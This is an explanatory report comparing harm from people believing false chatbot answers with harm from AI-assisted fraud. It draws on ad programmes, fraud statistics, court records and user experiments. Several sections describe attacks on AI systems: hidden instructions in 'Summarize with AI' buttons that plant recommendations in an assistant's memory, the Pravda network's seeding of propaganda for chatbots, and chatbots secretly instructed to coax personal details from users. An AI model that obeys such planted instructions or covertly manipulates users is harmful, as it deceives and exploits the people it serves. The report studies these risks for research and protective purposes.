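OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, on its free plan and its low-cost Go plan. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that advertising revenue was running at $1 billion a year at the end of August. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* puts the number of advertisers in late August at 20,000. By 21 October, more than 100,000 advertisers had used the system and 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT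 Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Ads are available in 89 countries by OpenAI's count and 83 by The Information's.

OpenAI matches ads to the subject of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads they have responded to before, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Advertisers receive totals, such as views and clicks, but not the chats. During the test, the company excluded ads from conversations about sensitive subjects such as health and politics, and from the accounts of people it believed were under 18. Free users could turn ads off in exchange for fewer messages a day.

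EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how OpenAI separates ads from ChatGPT's answers. One model interprets the conversation and picks out possible ads, an auction decides which one appears and at what price, and another model writes a neutral introduction to it. The ad appears below the reply, which a separate system generates. If the separation works as described, it is closer to the neutral listing in the book experiment than to the chatbot that argued for sponsored books.

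Google is also expanding advertising in AI Mode, which answers searches with AI-written text and lets people ask follow-up questions. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reports that Google was bringing AI Mode ads to ten more countries and, in the United States, adding them to follow-up answers. Google promised to label the ads clearly. In November, *Google AI Mode ads appear as deep as the fourth follow-up question* (Rijo, 2026) reported that American advertisers couldn't opt out, and that Google didn't tell them where in a conversation their ads had appeared. On 5 December, *Google planea anuncios en Gemini con datos de chats* (Dergarabedian, 2026) reported that Google was also preparing ads inside private chats with its Gemini assistant.

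Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think*, by contrast, commits the company to keeping Claude free of ads and of paid influence on its answers.

### Whether a labelled advertisement deceives

If a reader sees a product marked "sponsored" below an answer and understands that a company paid to put it there, they haven't been misled about why it appears. OpenAI defends its ads on these grounds, saying that it labels them, keeps them visually separate from the answers and doesn't let them influence what the answers say. It also argues that ads fund free access and may be useful to people considering a purchase.

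Critics reply that ads in a conversation differ from ads on a page of search results. Salvi and colleagues point out that people can learn to scroll past an ad on a web page, but in a chat the model that answers the question may also choose which products to mention and how to describe them. Anthropic gives the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would explore stress, habits and other possible causes, whereas ad funding creates an incentive to look for something to sell. Anthropic also argues that even ads kept separate from the answers reward a company for keeping people in the chat longer, and that advertising tends to spread once a business depends on it.

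These objections are mostly about incentives and what companies may do later, so they don't show that a separate, labelled ad deceives anyone today. Anthropic accepts that more transparent or opt-in advertising might avoid some of the problems. Both companies have money at stake, because OpenAI sells ads and Anthropic competes with it for subscribers.

A paid recommendation inside the answer is different because users can miss it even when it is labelled. In the book experiment, people who had seen both a warning and labels scored only 35% on average at identifying the promotion. A company that knows this and still has its chatbot argue for sponsors' products is relying on many users to mistake a sales pitch for advice. That comes close to deception, even though the company has disclosed the payment.

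OpenAI's claim that ads don't influence its chatbot's answers matters more than its ad labels, because users who believe the claim will trust the answer shown above an ad. If the company knew the claim was false, it would be lying to them. In March 2026 it reported that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust, but this is weak evidence that the answers are independent. Most people in the experiment by Sabour and colleagues found the manipulative assistants helpful, so users might trust the answers just as much even if ads influenced them.

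Outsiders could test the claim by asking the same shopping questions through accounts with and without ads, and counting how often the answers recommend advertisers' products. This would miss any bias built into the model that affects both kinds of account. To look for that, they could track how often ChatGPT recommends a company before and after the company starts advertising, and compare the change with that of similar companies that don't advertise.

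### Recommendations that companies plant

A company can also try to influence a chatbot without paying its deployer. Microsoft (2026) found that companies were hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons. When a reader clicks the button, the hidden text instructs the reader's assistant to remember the company as a trustworthy source or recommend it first. If this works, it could bias the assistant's answers to later questions unrelated to the page.

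Microsoft identified more than 50 different hidden prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, and noted that free tools for this were available. The practice therefore isn't limited to criminals or hostile states. The figures count attempts, so they don't show how many assistants stored the instructions or how many users then received a biased recommendation.

This is harder to defend than a labelled ad because the company disguises its promotion as a convenience for the reader, who has no reason to connect a later recommendation with a button they once clicked. The deployer earns nothing from the promotion and has reason to stop it, since biased answers make its product worse.

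### The Pravda network

Propagandists may be trying something similar on a much larger scale. Pravda is a Moscow-based network of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. But few people seem to read them. The Decoder reports that one of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots instead of people, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Researchers call this tactic "LLM grooming".

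In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread, and reported that the chatbots repeated the falsehoods in 33% of their answers. Later that year, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids*, challenged the idea that grooming explains such answers. From Manchester and Bern, they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions about Kremlin-linked stories. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites. An article from the University of Technology Sydney summarizes these results (UTS, 2025).

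Alyukov and colleagues attribute those references to "data voids", subjects on which a search finds few reliable pages. If a village appears in the news only because a propaganda site invented an event there, a chatbot that searches for the event may find only the invented story. Consistent with this, Suzgun and colleagues found that most errors with ordinary news occurred because the chatbot failed to find the right page.

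The choice of questions could explain most of the difference between 33% and 5%. Suppose, for illustration, that chatbots repeat a false story 40% of the time when no reliable page covers it, and 2% of the time when one does. An auditor would get a rate of about 32% if 80% of the questions came from data voids, but about 6% from the same chatbots if only 10% did. NewsGuard chose only false stories that the network had already spread, so its questions were likely to find the chatbots' weak points.

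The timing of an audit may also matter. NewsGuard's stories included a claim that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Donald Trump's social network, Truth Social. When Alyukov and colleagues asked chatbots about it, none referred to a Pravda site, according to their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025). In an informal check for the UTS article, ChatGPT and Copilot dismissed the same story and linked to fact-checks. Publicity about a false story gives journalists a reason to debunk it, and their articles then fill the gap in reliable coverage. A later audit with the same questions can therefore find a lower rate even if the chatbots haven't improved.

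Neither audit used a representative sample of what people ask. NewsGuard's figure is useful as a warning about obscure falsehoods, but it doesn't mean that a third of chatbots' answers about Ukraine contain propaganda. Alyukov and colleagues describe their analysis as small-scale, and its 13 questions are too few to rule out a serious problem on subjects they didn't test. In the 2026 test by NPR and NewsGuard, chatbots mostly debunked well-known propaganda, which also suggests that the remaining risk lies with less familiar stories.

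Data voids and deliberate planting can also work together. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may target data voids to influence chatbots. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, treats some failures as accidents caused by widely copied falsehoods and others as the result of deliberate attempts to corrupt chatbots. A propagandist who fills a data void is manipulating the chatbot's answer, even though this works only because nobody else has written about the subject.

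The two sides disagree about whether the sheer number of articles matters. If it does, 3.6 million articles could make chatbots repeat a falsehood even when good sources contradict it. If data voids are the main cause, most of those articles are wasted, and one page on a neglected subject may be as effective as a thousand. Researchers could test this by comparing false stories that fact-checkers have covered with ones they haven't, choosing stories with similar numbers of Pravda articles. So far, the low rates at which chatbots repeat debunked stories favour the data-void explanation.

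### Chatbots that collect personal details

Some third parties want information from the user rather than influence over the user's beliefs. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, randomly assigned 502 people to chat with one of 12 chatbots. Three were ordinary, and the other nine had hidden instructions to collect personal details in one of three ways. "Direct" chatbots asked for them. "User-benefit" chatbots helped first and then asked. "Reciprocal" chatbots also offered sympathy, told short stories about other people's experiences and promised confidentiality.

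All three kinds of malicious chatbot collected significantly more personal data than the ordinary ones. More than 90% of their users disclosed some, compared with 24% of people who saw a form asking for it in exchange for a more personalized chat. People most often gave their age, hobbies and country, though some revealed health conditions or their income.

The direct and user-benefit chatbots collected the most, but their users often felt that the chatbot asked for too much and that its questions had little to do with the conversation. Many gave false answers. The researchers confirmed 40 cases of false answers by checking them against recruitment records and looking for obvious inventions. Of these, 33 involved direct or user-benefit chatbots, four involved reciprocal ones and three involved ordinary ones.

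People trusted the reciprocal chatbots about as much as the ordinary ones and found their questions just as relevant. These chatbots collected fewer details than the other malicious ones, but the researchers' software counted false details as well as true ones, so the gap in accurate information was probably smaller.

The participants knew they were in a study, and may have revealed more than they would to an unknown chatbot online. But many lied even about facts they had already given to the recruitment company, which suggests they saw the chatbot as a real privacy risk. The models were also small or old by current standards, and the largest seemed to collect more information than the others without arousing much more suspicion.

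Setting up such a chatbot takes little expertise, because several websites let anyone publish a custom chatbot by writing instructions for an existing model. OpenAI's store alone had more than three million custom chatbots. A fraudster might prefer a sympathetic chatbot even if it collected less information, because people who trust a chatbot are less likely to give it false details, which would make a phishing email look fake.

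## How common each route is

Someone who loses money to fraud may report it to a bank or the police, which leaves a record. Someone who believes a chatbot's false answer can't report it until they notice the mistake, which they may never do. So the FBI publishes figures for AI-related crime, but no agency publishes figures for misreading. Comparing the two routes requires estimating the prevalence of each, meaning the share of a given population it affects in a given period.

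### Complaints and survey answers

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* counts 1,008,597 complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, with reported losses of $20.877 billion. It labels 22,364 of the complaints (2.2%) as AI-related, and these account for $893 million (4.3%) of the losses. The bureau did not use the label in earlier years, so the figures can't show a trend. The table gives the AI-related share for some common crimes.

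| Crime | AI-related complaints | Share of complaints | AI-related losses | Share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Employment fraud | 691 | 2.8% | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Romance and other confidence fraud | 626 | 2.7% | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Fake technical support | 574 | 1.2% | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
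| Phishing and spoofing | 803 | 0.4% | $10.3 million | 4.8% |

In business email compromise, a fraudster poses as an executive or supplier to get a company to send money. The breakdown by crime covers nearly 90% of the losses but only about 13,500 of the 22,364 AI-related complaints, so the shares of complaints may be somewhat too low.

Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the AI-related losses. It is also the main reason the average loss in AI-related complaints is about $40,000, almost twice the average for all complaints. Investment scams cost victims more than $100,000 on average whether or not the complaint mentions AI, and they make up a larger share of AI-related complaints than of all complaints. The higher average is therefore weak evidence that AI helps scammers take more from each victim.

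A survey produced a much higher figure. For *United States of Scams* (2026), Gallup asked 5,173 American adults whether they or someone in their household had lost money to a scam in 2025. About 6% said they had, and another 4% said someone they lived with had. They said 12% of these scams involved AI or a deepfake. Gallup drew the sample from a panel that represents the whole adult population, so it includes people who never told the authorities (Ash, *Scam Victims Report Billions Lost and Harm to Mental Health*, 2026). But the 12% is based on only about 500 scams, so its margin of error is about three percentage points either way.

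The 2.2% and the 12% can both be right because they measure different things. The FBI labels a complaint as AI-related when it contains a reference to AI, and its total includes crimes such as harassment and data breaches. Gallup counted only cases where someone was tricked out of money, and asked about AI in each one. Someone reporting a scam to the FBI may not think to mention that the caller's voice sounded artificial. If 12% of complainants suspected AI and one in five of those mentioned it, the FBI would label about 2% of complaints.

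The two figures also cover different victims. Only 13% of the scams in the Gallup survey reached the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which collects consumer complaints, or federal law enforcement, while more than half of victims told a bank. The share that reached federal authorities rose from 3% for losses under $125 to 20% for losses of $2,000 or more, so official complaints over-represent scams with large losses. Nobody knows whether victims who suspect AI are more likely to complain than others.

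### What victims notice

Both figures depend on what victims think happened to them. If scammers used AI in a share a of all scams, victims noticed it in a share s of those, and victims wrongly suspected it in a share f of the rest, then

share reported as AI = a · s + (1 − a) · f

Very different values of a are consistent with Gallup's result, as these invented examples show.

| Scams that used AI | Victims who noticed it | Victims who wrongly suspected it | Share reported as AI |
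|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 10% | 12% |
| 20% | 40% | 5% | 12% |
| 50% | 20% | 4% | 12% |

Victims can easily miss a scammer's use of AI, because a message that a chatbot has translated or corrected for grammar looks ordinary. All 34 scam-compound insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI used ChatGPT in their daily work, but their victims saw only the replies. Only 0.4% of phishing complaints mention AI, but that probably understates its use, because researchers who analyse the text of scam messages often find AI in a far larger share of them.

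Victims can also suspect AI when none was used. In one of the listening experiments by Lavan and colleagues, people mistook almost four in ten real voices for artificial ones. News about deepfakes gives victims a ready explanation, and some may find it less embarrassing to have lost money to a sophisticated AI scam than to an ordinary one.

The FBI reports that investment scams with a reported link to AI caused $632 million in losses, out of more than $8 billion for all investment scams. It concludes from this gap that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. That may well be true, but the same gap would appear if most investment scams didn't use AI.

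The label also covers more than language models. The FBI's examples include a cloned voice that imitates a relative in distress, videos of celebrities endorsing an investment, and job applicants who use a false voice in an online interview. Victims reported losing more than $5 million to the distress calls. The definition would even cover a complaint about a worthless "AI trading" product if a person wrote the whole sales pitch. Gallup's question also covers more than language models because it combined AI with deepfakes. Neither source gives a figure for fraud that used generated text.

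### The $6.3 billion estimate

The Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, estimates in *The Scam Economy* (2026) that AI-enabled crime cost Americans $6.3 billion in 2025, including losses that victims didn't report. The federation multiplied the $893 million in losses reported to the FBI by 7.1, because about 14% of fraud victims in a 2017 government survey had reported the crime to law enforcement, and 1 divided by 0.14 is about 7.1.

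The federation's method assumes that if 14% of victims report, their reports cover 14% of the money. Gallup's results suggest that the reports cover more, because victims are more likely to report large losses. Suppose that 900 people lose $500 each and 100 people lose $20,000 each. At Gallup's rates for losses of those sizes, 11% of the first group and 20% of the second would report. That makes 119 reports from 1,000 victims, or about 12%, so the method would multiply reported losses by 8.4. But the reports cover $449,500 of the $2.45 million lost, or about 18%, so the correct multiplier is about 5.5. The method would overstate these losses by more than half.

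A second assumption probably makes the estimate too low. The 14% covers reports to any law enforcement agency, but the FBI's figures don't include victims who report only to local police. In Gallup's survey, victims reported 18% of scams to state or local police and 7% to federal law enforcement.

Gallup's figures give a rough idea of how much these assumptions matter. If victims report 20% of large losses to the FBI, the multiplier is 5 and the total for AI is about $4.5 billion. But the 20% includes reports to the FTC. If federal law enforcement receives the same fraction of those reports as it does for scams in general, it learns of about 11% of large losses, and the total is about $8 billion. The Consumer Federation of America notes that some studies find reporting rates as low as 4 to 5%, which would put the total around $20 billion.

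All these totals depend on the AI label being accurate, which is the weakest assumption behind them. Losses in AI-assisted scams could be several times higher if victims recognise AI in only a fifth of the scams that use it, or lower if many victims suspect AI wrongly. The $6.3 billion is best read as a rough estimate of the losses Americans would have linked to AI if every victim had complained.

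The Consumer Federation of America's press release for the update, *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), makes a clearer mistake by presenting the $6.3 billion as money that AI "added" to the national total. The federation's estimate of $148.2 billion for all online crime already includes the $6.3 billion, because the FBI applies its AI label to complaints that are part of its total.

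Gallup puts scam losses at about $68 billion, less than half the federation's figure but more than four times the $16 billion that victims reported to the FTC. Gallup's estimate is lower than the federation's partly because it left out most identity theft and asked each household only about its costliest scam, while the federation included crimes against businesses. The federation also applied a reporting rate for individuals to those crimes, which turned $3 billion of reported business email compromise into $21.6 billion. Gallup's total depends heavily on a few very large losses. The typical scam in its survey cost $500, while the average was $5,578.

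Even an accurate figure for losses in AI-assisted scams would not measure the losses AI caused, because some gangs would have taken the same money without it.

### How much scam email AI writes

Researchers can avoid relying on victims by analysing the messages themselves. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) describes a study by the email-security company with Columbia University and the University of Chicago. The researchers ran detection software on hundreds of thousands of malicious emails that Barracuda had caught. To measure how often the software wrongly attributed emails to AI, they first ran it on emails from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, nearly all of which people must have written. They used this false-alarm rate to correct their later results, and estimated that by April 2025 AI was writing at least 51% of spam and 14% of emails used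 in business email compromise.

The correction assumes that human scammers still write as they did in 2022. If people have picked up the style of chatbots, or copy phrases from generated text, the detectors will now wrongly flag more human-written emails than they did in the old sample. Most recipients were in countries where English is widely spoken, so the figures may not apply elsewhere.

The 51% figure is for spam, which includes a great deal of unwanted advertising as well as fraud, so it is not a share of scams. The 14% for business email compromise is more relevant here. That kind of fraud depends on imitating a particular person to a particular company, and senders had apparently found less use for AI in it. The study's lead author, Hao, told Columbia Engineering that attackers mainly use AI to reduce typing and grammar errors, not to change their strategies.

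Other companies have published very different figures. Hoxhunt, which trains employees to recognise phishing, analysed suspicious emails that its customers' staff had reported. Its *Phishing Trends Report 2026* (2026) describes its subject as attacks that get past security filters. SC Media's *AI phishing, malicious SVGs continues after surge over holidays* (2026) reports that AI's share was under 5% for most of 2025 and then jumped. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on AI-written phishing, reports that KnowBe4, another training company, gave a figure of 82% in 2025.

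| Source | Messages examined | Share that used AI |
|---|---|---|
| Barracuda and the universities | Spam that filters caught, April 2025 | at least 51% |
| Barracuda and the universities | Business email compromise that filters caught, April 2025 | at least 14% |
| Hoxhunt | Phishing that employees reported, January to November 2025 | under 5% |
| Hoxhunt | The same, December 2025 | 56% |
| Hoxhunt | The same, January 2026 | 40% |
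| KnowBe4 | Phishing emails, 2025 report | 82% |

These percentages can't all measure the same thing, because emails that filters catch differ from those that get through, and the companies look for different signs of AI. One of Hoxhunt's signs was descriptive comments in an email's code, which chatbots tend to add when they write code. That may miss an email whose text a chatbot wrote but whose code came from an old template. A rise from under 5% to 56% in a single month also looks more like a few large campaigns than a sudden change among scammers generally. All three companies sell protection against phishing and benefit when the threat looks large, although Hoxhunt still published the lowest figure.

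The evidence is weaker still for text messages. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) used Reddit posts to study mobile phone scams and found that scams that try to get the recipient to reply rose sharply between 2022 and 2023, as chatbots became widely available. However, the researchers could not tell which messages AI had written. Cheap kits for setting up phishing campaigns also spread in those years and could explain some of the growth in scams generally.

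National totals from outside the United States don't show a simple link between AI and losses either. UK Finance, which represents British banks, reported £1.17 billion of payment fraud in 2024, about the same as in 2023. Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre reported losses of A$2.03 billion in 2024, about a quarter less than the year before. Chatbots became much more widely used over the same period. AI could still have kept these totals from falling further, and neither total separates scams that used AI from those that didn't. But in these countries, AI's effect was too small to outweigh the other influences on fraud.

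### Invented citations in court

Courts provide one of the few good records of misreading, because opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to check every source. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions involving material that AI invented, most often citations of cases that don't exist. It had more than 500 entries by November 2025 and has kept growing. Some of the people who submitted this material are lawyers, and many others are representing themselves.

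Each entry in the database usually shows that someone asked a question, received invented text and put it before a judge, who could impose a penalty. Most surveys and audits can't trace an error that far. But the database doesn't prove that everyone in it believed what they filed. A lawyer short of time may have submitted a brief without reading it, which isn't quite the same as being persuaded by a false answer.

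The count is also hard to turn into a rate. It leaves out fabrications that nobody noticed and those that a lawyer withdrew before a judge wrote about them. Nobody knows how many filings people prepared with a chatbot, and the total number of cases is a poor substitute, because most of the tens of millions that American courts alone receive each year involve little legal argument. The count could be growing because more people are using chatbots, because they are checking less, or because judges have become more alert, and it could grow even while error rates fall.

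Mistakes in court filings are also unusually easy for others to discover. Others can check whether a cited case exists, and an opponent gains by pointing out one that doesn't. If a chatbot gives someone the wrong notice period for ending a lease, they may pay an extra month's rent, and no one else has a reason to look into it.

### What companies' records show

AI companies can see conversations that never reach a court. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), most of them at Anthropic, used a language model to classify about 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They looked for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, such as Claude emphatically confirming that the user was being persecuted, and found severe potential for this in about one conversation in 1,300.

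At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 77,000 such exchanges. But the study measured the potential for harm, and its classifier had only the text of the conversation, so it couldn't show whether the user already held the belief or later rejected it. Users who appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it still tended to rate the conversation favourably, so a company can't rely on complaints or low ratings to find these cases.

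The estimate of one in 1,300 also leaves out most ordinary misreading, because it covers only severe distortions of someone's picture of reality. A user who believed a wrong date or an outdated tax rule would not be counted.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others used it for scams. This estimate doesn't measure how many people were protected or harmed. A person who checks a suspicious message protects one potential victim, but a scammer can send one generated message to thousands of people. OpenAI may also miss many of the scammers, because some of their requests, such as translating a friendly greeting, look innocent. If ChatGPT wrongly tells someone that a scam message is genuine, they may lose money through both routes, by trusting the answer and then the scammer.

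Surveys and browsing records give some idea of how often people check AI output. In a 2025 survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, covering 47 countries, two-thirds of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy. The figure doesn't show how often they had done so or whether the output was wrong. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a Google search page included an AI summary, they clicked on one of the summary's sources in about 1% of visits. In the other visits, they may have checked elsewhere, already known the answer, or ignored the summary. Low rates of checking make misreading possible, but these figures don't measure how often people misread AI answers.

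### What incident trackers collect

Several organisations keep lists of harms involving AI. The AI Incident Database collects reports, mostly from the press, and groups those about the same event. The MIT AI Incident Tracker sorts the database's entries by type of risk, with one category for false or misleading information and another for fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. A chatbot's false accusation against a radio host would go in the first category, and an advertisement that used a clone of his voice would go in the second. The OECD runs a monitor that draws on news articles.

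Comparing the two categories would mostly show which cases journalists can report, not which route is more common. A reporter covering a fraud has a victim who knows what happened, a sum of money and often a police investigation. A typical misreading has none of these. Suppose that in some year AI-assisted fraud harms 10,000 people and misreading harms 100,000. If one fraud in 100 gets into the news but only one misreading in 10,000 does, the trackers will record 100 frauds and 10 misreadings. Fraud would then appear ten times as common as misreading, even though it harmed a tenth as many people.

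Misreading gets into the news when its result resembles a crime or an accident. Reuters reported on Wongbandue because he had died, his family was willing to talk and the chat transcript had survived. A thousand people who each chose a slightly worse pension after bad advice would not make such a story, even if their combined losses were large.

The entries aren't comparable units either. One entry in the OECD's monitor, *AI Now Generates Majority of Global Spam and Malicious Emails* (2025), covers the Barracuda study and was included because of a news article about it. A study of hundreds of thousands of emails thus counts as one entry, as a single fraudulent phone call might. The entry's title also overstates the results, since the researchers found a majority only for spam and drew their data from one company's customers rather than the whole world.

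Trackers are still useful for identifying what kinds of harm occur. An entry may alert banks and platforms to a new type of scam long before any survey could. But a rise in one category may reflect a change in press coverage or in the tracker's methods, so it is a poor guide to how common that harm is.

### An estimate for misreading

Without a direct count, one can estimate misreading from its parts:

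accepted false answers = answers seen × share false × share accepted

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that 700 million weekly users were sending about 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, and that about 24% of messages were requests for information. That is about six requests per user each week, or roughly 300 a year. Many people now see more AI answers than this, because the figure excludes requests for practical advice, other chatbots and AI summaries in search results.

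The other two parts are much less certain. The table's starting guess is that 5% of these answers are false in a way that matters to the question and that users accept half of those. The table then shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Case | Answers a year | Share false | Share accepted | Accepted false answers per user per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting guess | 300 | 5% | 50% | 7.5 |
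| Fewer answers | 100 | 5% | 50% | 2.5 |
| More answers | 1,000 | 5% | 50% | 25 |
| Fewer errors | 300 | 1% | 50% | 1.5 |
| More errors | 300 | 20% | 50% | 30 |
| Wary users | 300 | 5% | 10% | 1.5 |
| Trusting users | 300 | 5% | 80% | 12 |
| Everything low | 100 | 1% | 10% | 0.1 |
| Everything high | 1,000 | 20% | 80% | 160 |

The highest result is 1,600 times the lowest, so the calculation can't provide a useful figure for how many false answers people believe. Of the three inputs, the share of answers that are false contributes most to this range. It varies by a factor of 20, and auditors have not measured it on a representative sample of what people ask.

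An estimate based on the acceptance rate from laboratory experiments would look more precise than it is. In some experiments people accepted about four in five wrong answers, but mostly on subjects they knew little about. The experiments also measure what people answer a minute later. Outside the laboratory, people may discover the mistake afterwards, for example when they arrive at a shop they thought was open and find it closed.

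Multiplying averages also gives the wrong answer when the share of false answers is related to how readily people accept them. Suppose that 80% of questions are on familiar subjects, where 2% of answers are false and people would accept a fifth of the false ones. The other 20% are on obscure subjects, where 20% of answers are false and people would accept four-fifths of those. Averaged over all questions, 5.6% of answers are false and the acceptance rate is 32%, so multiplying them gives 1.8%. The true share of answers that are both false and accepted is 3.5%, nearly twice as high, because most of the errors occur where people are least able to spot them. Using the laboratory rate of 80% would give 4.5%, which is too high. If chatbots' errors were mostly glaring ones on subjects people knew well, multiplying averages would give too high a figure.

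If every false belief counts, misreading is very probably more common than AI-assisted fraud, though the comparison is rough. Gallup found that 6% of American adults personally lost money to a scam in 2025, and victims suspected AI in 12% of scams, so about 0.7% of adults lost money to a scam they suspected involved AI. Even with a low value for every input, the estimate for misreading implies that about one chatbot user in ten would accept a false answer in a year.

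That comparison understates the relative harm of fraud, since all of Gallup's victims lost money and most false answers do no damage. It is more useful to compare how many people each route harms. With the starting guess of 7.5 accepted false answers a year, misreading would harm as many people as suspected AI scams if about one accepted falsehood in 1,000 cost somebody money or did comparable harm. The required share would be about one in 14 if every input were low and one in 22,000 if every input were high. Nobody has measured the actual share, so the evidence doesn't establish which route harms more people.

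Fraud probably does more harm on average than a false answer. Scammers aim to take as much as they can, and some victims of investment fraud lose their life savings. A few false answers will do as much damage as any fraud, but most will waste an hour or cost a small sum.

### A survey that could count both

To compare the two routes fairly, researchers would ask the same people about both, over the same year and with the same definition of harm. They would recruit a random sample of adults, including people who don't use chatbots, and count any mistaken belief, whether caused by a fraudster or a chatbot, that led someone to lose at least $100, change their medical care or miss a legal deadline.

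Researchers could measure how often people misread answers by adapting the field study of how often people accept false ones. Participants would share a year of saved conversations, and experts would grade only the answers about money, health and law. People rarely keep a record of search summaries, so a browser extension could save those as participants saw them.

For fraud, victims would give researchers the messages they received. The researchers couldn't reliably tell whether AI wrote any one message, but they could estimate the share written by AI across the whole group by testing their detectors on older messages, as the Barracuda study did. This estimate would be better than victims' guesses, but it would miss scammers who used a chatbot only to plan the conversation or research the target.

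A sample of about 3,400 people, fewer than Gallup surveyed, would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting the difference if one route harmed 0.7% of adults in a year and the other harmed 1.4%. But it would yield only about 24 cases of one kind and 48 of the other, too few to compare medical harm with financial harm or older people with younger ones. The larger difficulty would be persuading a random sample to share their private conversations. People who had asked about an embarrassing illness or a secret debt might refuse, and false answers to such questions are among those that could do the most damage.

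## Which protections work

A warning that makes people doubt everything a chatbot writes will lead them to reject some true answers along with some false ones, so a fair trial has to measure both effects. Researchers have run many trials on chatbots' answers and on political persuasion, but few on fraud.

The remedies people recommend depend on what they think goes wrong. People who think nobody vouches for a chatbot's answers want to warn readers and get them to check. Others hold the deployer responsible and want it to show how uncertain the answers are and what sources they rely on, or to compensate people for errors. When third parties use AI to deceive, people who think the work involved in fraud used to limit it want to label AI content, detect it and cut criminals off from the tools. Those who doubt that explanation would rather strengthen protections at the banks and platforms that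 scams have to pass through, whether or not AI wrote the messages.

### Sources, explanations and visible doubt

Two experiments measured the effect of changing how a chatbot presents its answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) gave 308 Americans hard factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) had about 400 people answer logic questions from the American law-school entrance test, then showed them a chatbot's advice. In both experiments, the researchers made half of the chatbot's answers wrong.

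| Questions | What the chatbot showed | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| Factual | Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Factual | Answer and source links | 73% | 68% |
| Factual | Answer, explanation and links | 80% | 77% |
| Law test | Answer and explanation | 66% | 56% |
| Law test | The same, with a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% |
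| Law test | The same, with doubtful words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Law test | An argument that left the reader to work out the answer | 58% | 37% |

The law-test rows count only cases where the advice contradicted the person's first answer, so they aren't directly comparable with the others.

Source links helped people whether the chatbot was right or wrong. Explanations made people follow the chatbot more often in both cases, and adding one to the links removed nearly all of the links' benefit when the chatbot was wrong. Most people (189 of the 308) never clicked a link. When the chatbot was wrong, people gave the right answer 20% of the time without links, 24% when they had links but didn't click, and 37% when they clicked. Those who clicked may have been more careful anyway. The links were also real and relevant, whereas Oumi found that readers often couldn't verify Google's summaries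 from the pages the summaries linked to.

Many people missed even obvious errors. One wrong explanation included the claim that over two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, alongside population figures of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People followed self-contradictory explanations like this one 70% of the time, compared with 83% for consistent ones.

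Highlighting doubtful words made people more cautious in general. It reduced the following of wrong advice by 18 percentage points and of right advice by 14, though the second reduction could be due to chance. If a remedy costs L points on right answers and saves G points on wrong ones, and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, it is worthwhile only when the share of wrong answers is above

L/(L + G)

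The figure is 14/32, or about 44%, for highlighting and 8/27, or about 30%, for leaving readers to work out the answer. Good chatbots are wrong much less often than either figure on most subjects, although they will be wrong more often when their answers contradict what the reader already thinks.

The highlighting may have failed because it marked words the model had given a low probability, and a word can be improbable just because the model could have phrased a true sentence in several ways. Steyvers and colleagues got better results by rewording whole explanations to match the model's confidence. This supports training chatbots to hedge, provided the hedges are accurate.

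### Confidence ratings and general warnings

Inaccurate confidence ratings can mislead people. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were wrong, including one that gave five times the correct starting dose. Most answers came with a sign of high or low confidence, which the researchers assigned regardless of whether the answer was right.

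On a five-point scale of accuracy, people rated answers marked as high-confidence 3.77 on average and those marked as low-confidence 3.62. Their average ratings for right and wrong answers were almost exactly the same as these, respectively, so a meaningless confidence rating influenced people about as much as whether the answer was right. The experiment doesn't show what accurate confidence ratings would do. Warren and colleagues also found that people disagree about what such ratings mean. One of the eight people they interviewed took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already verified the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

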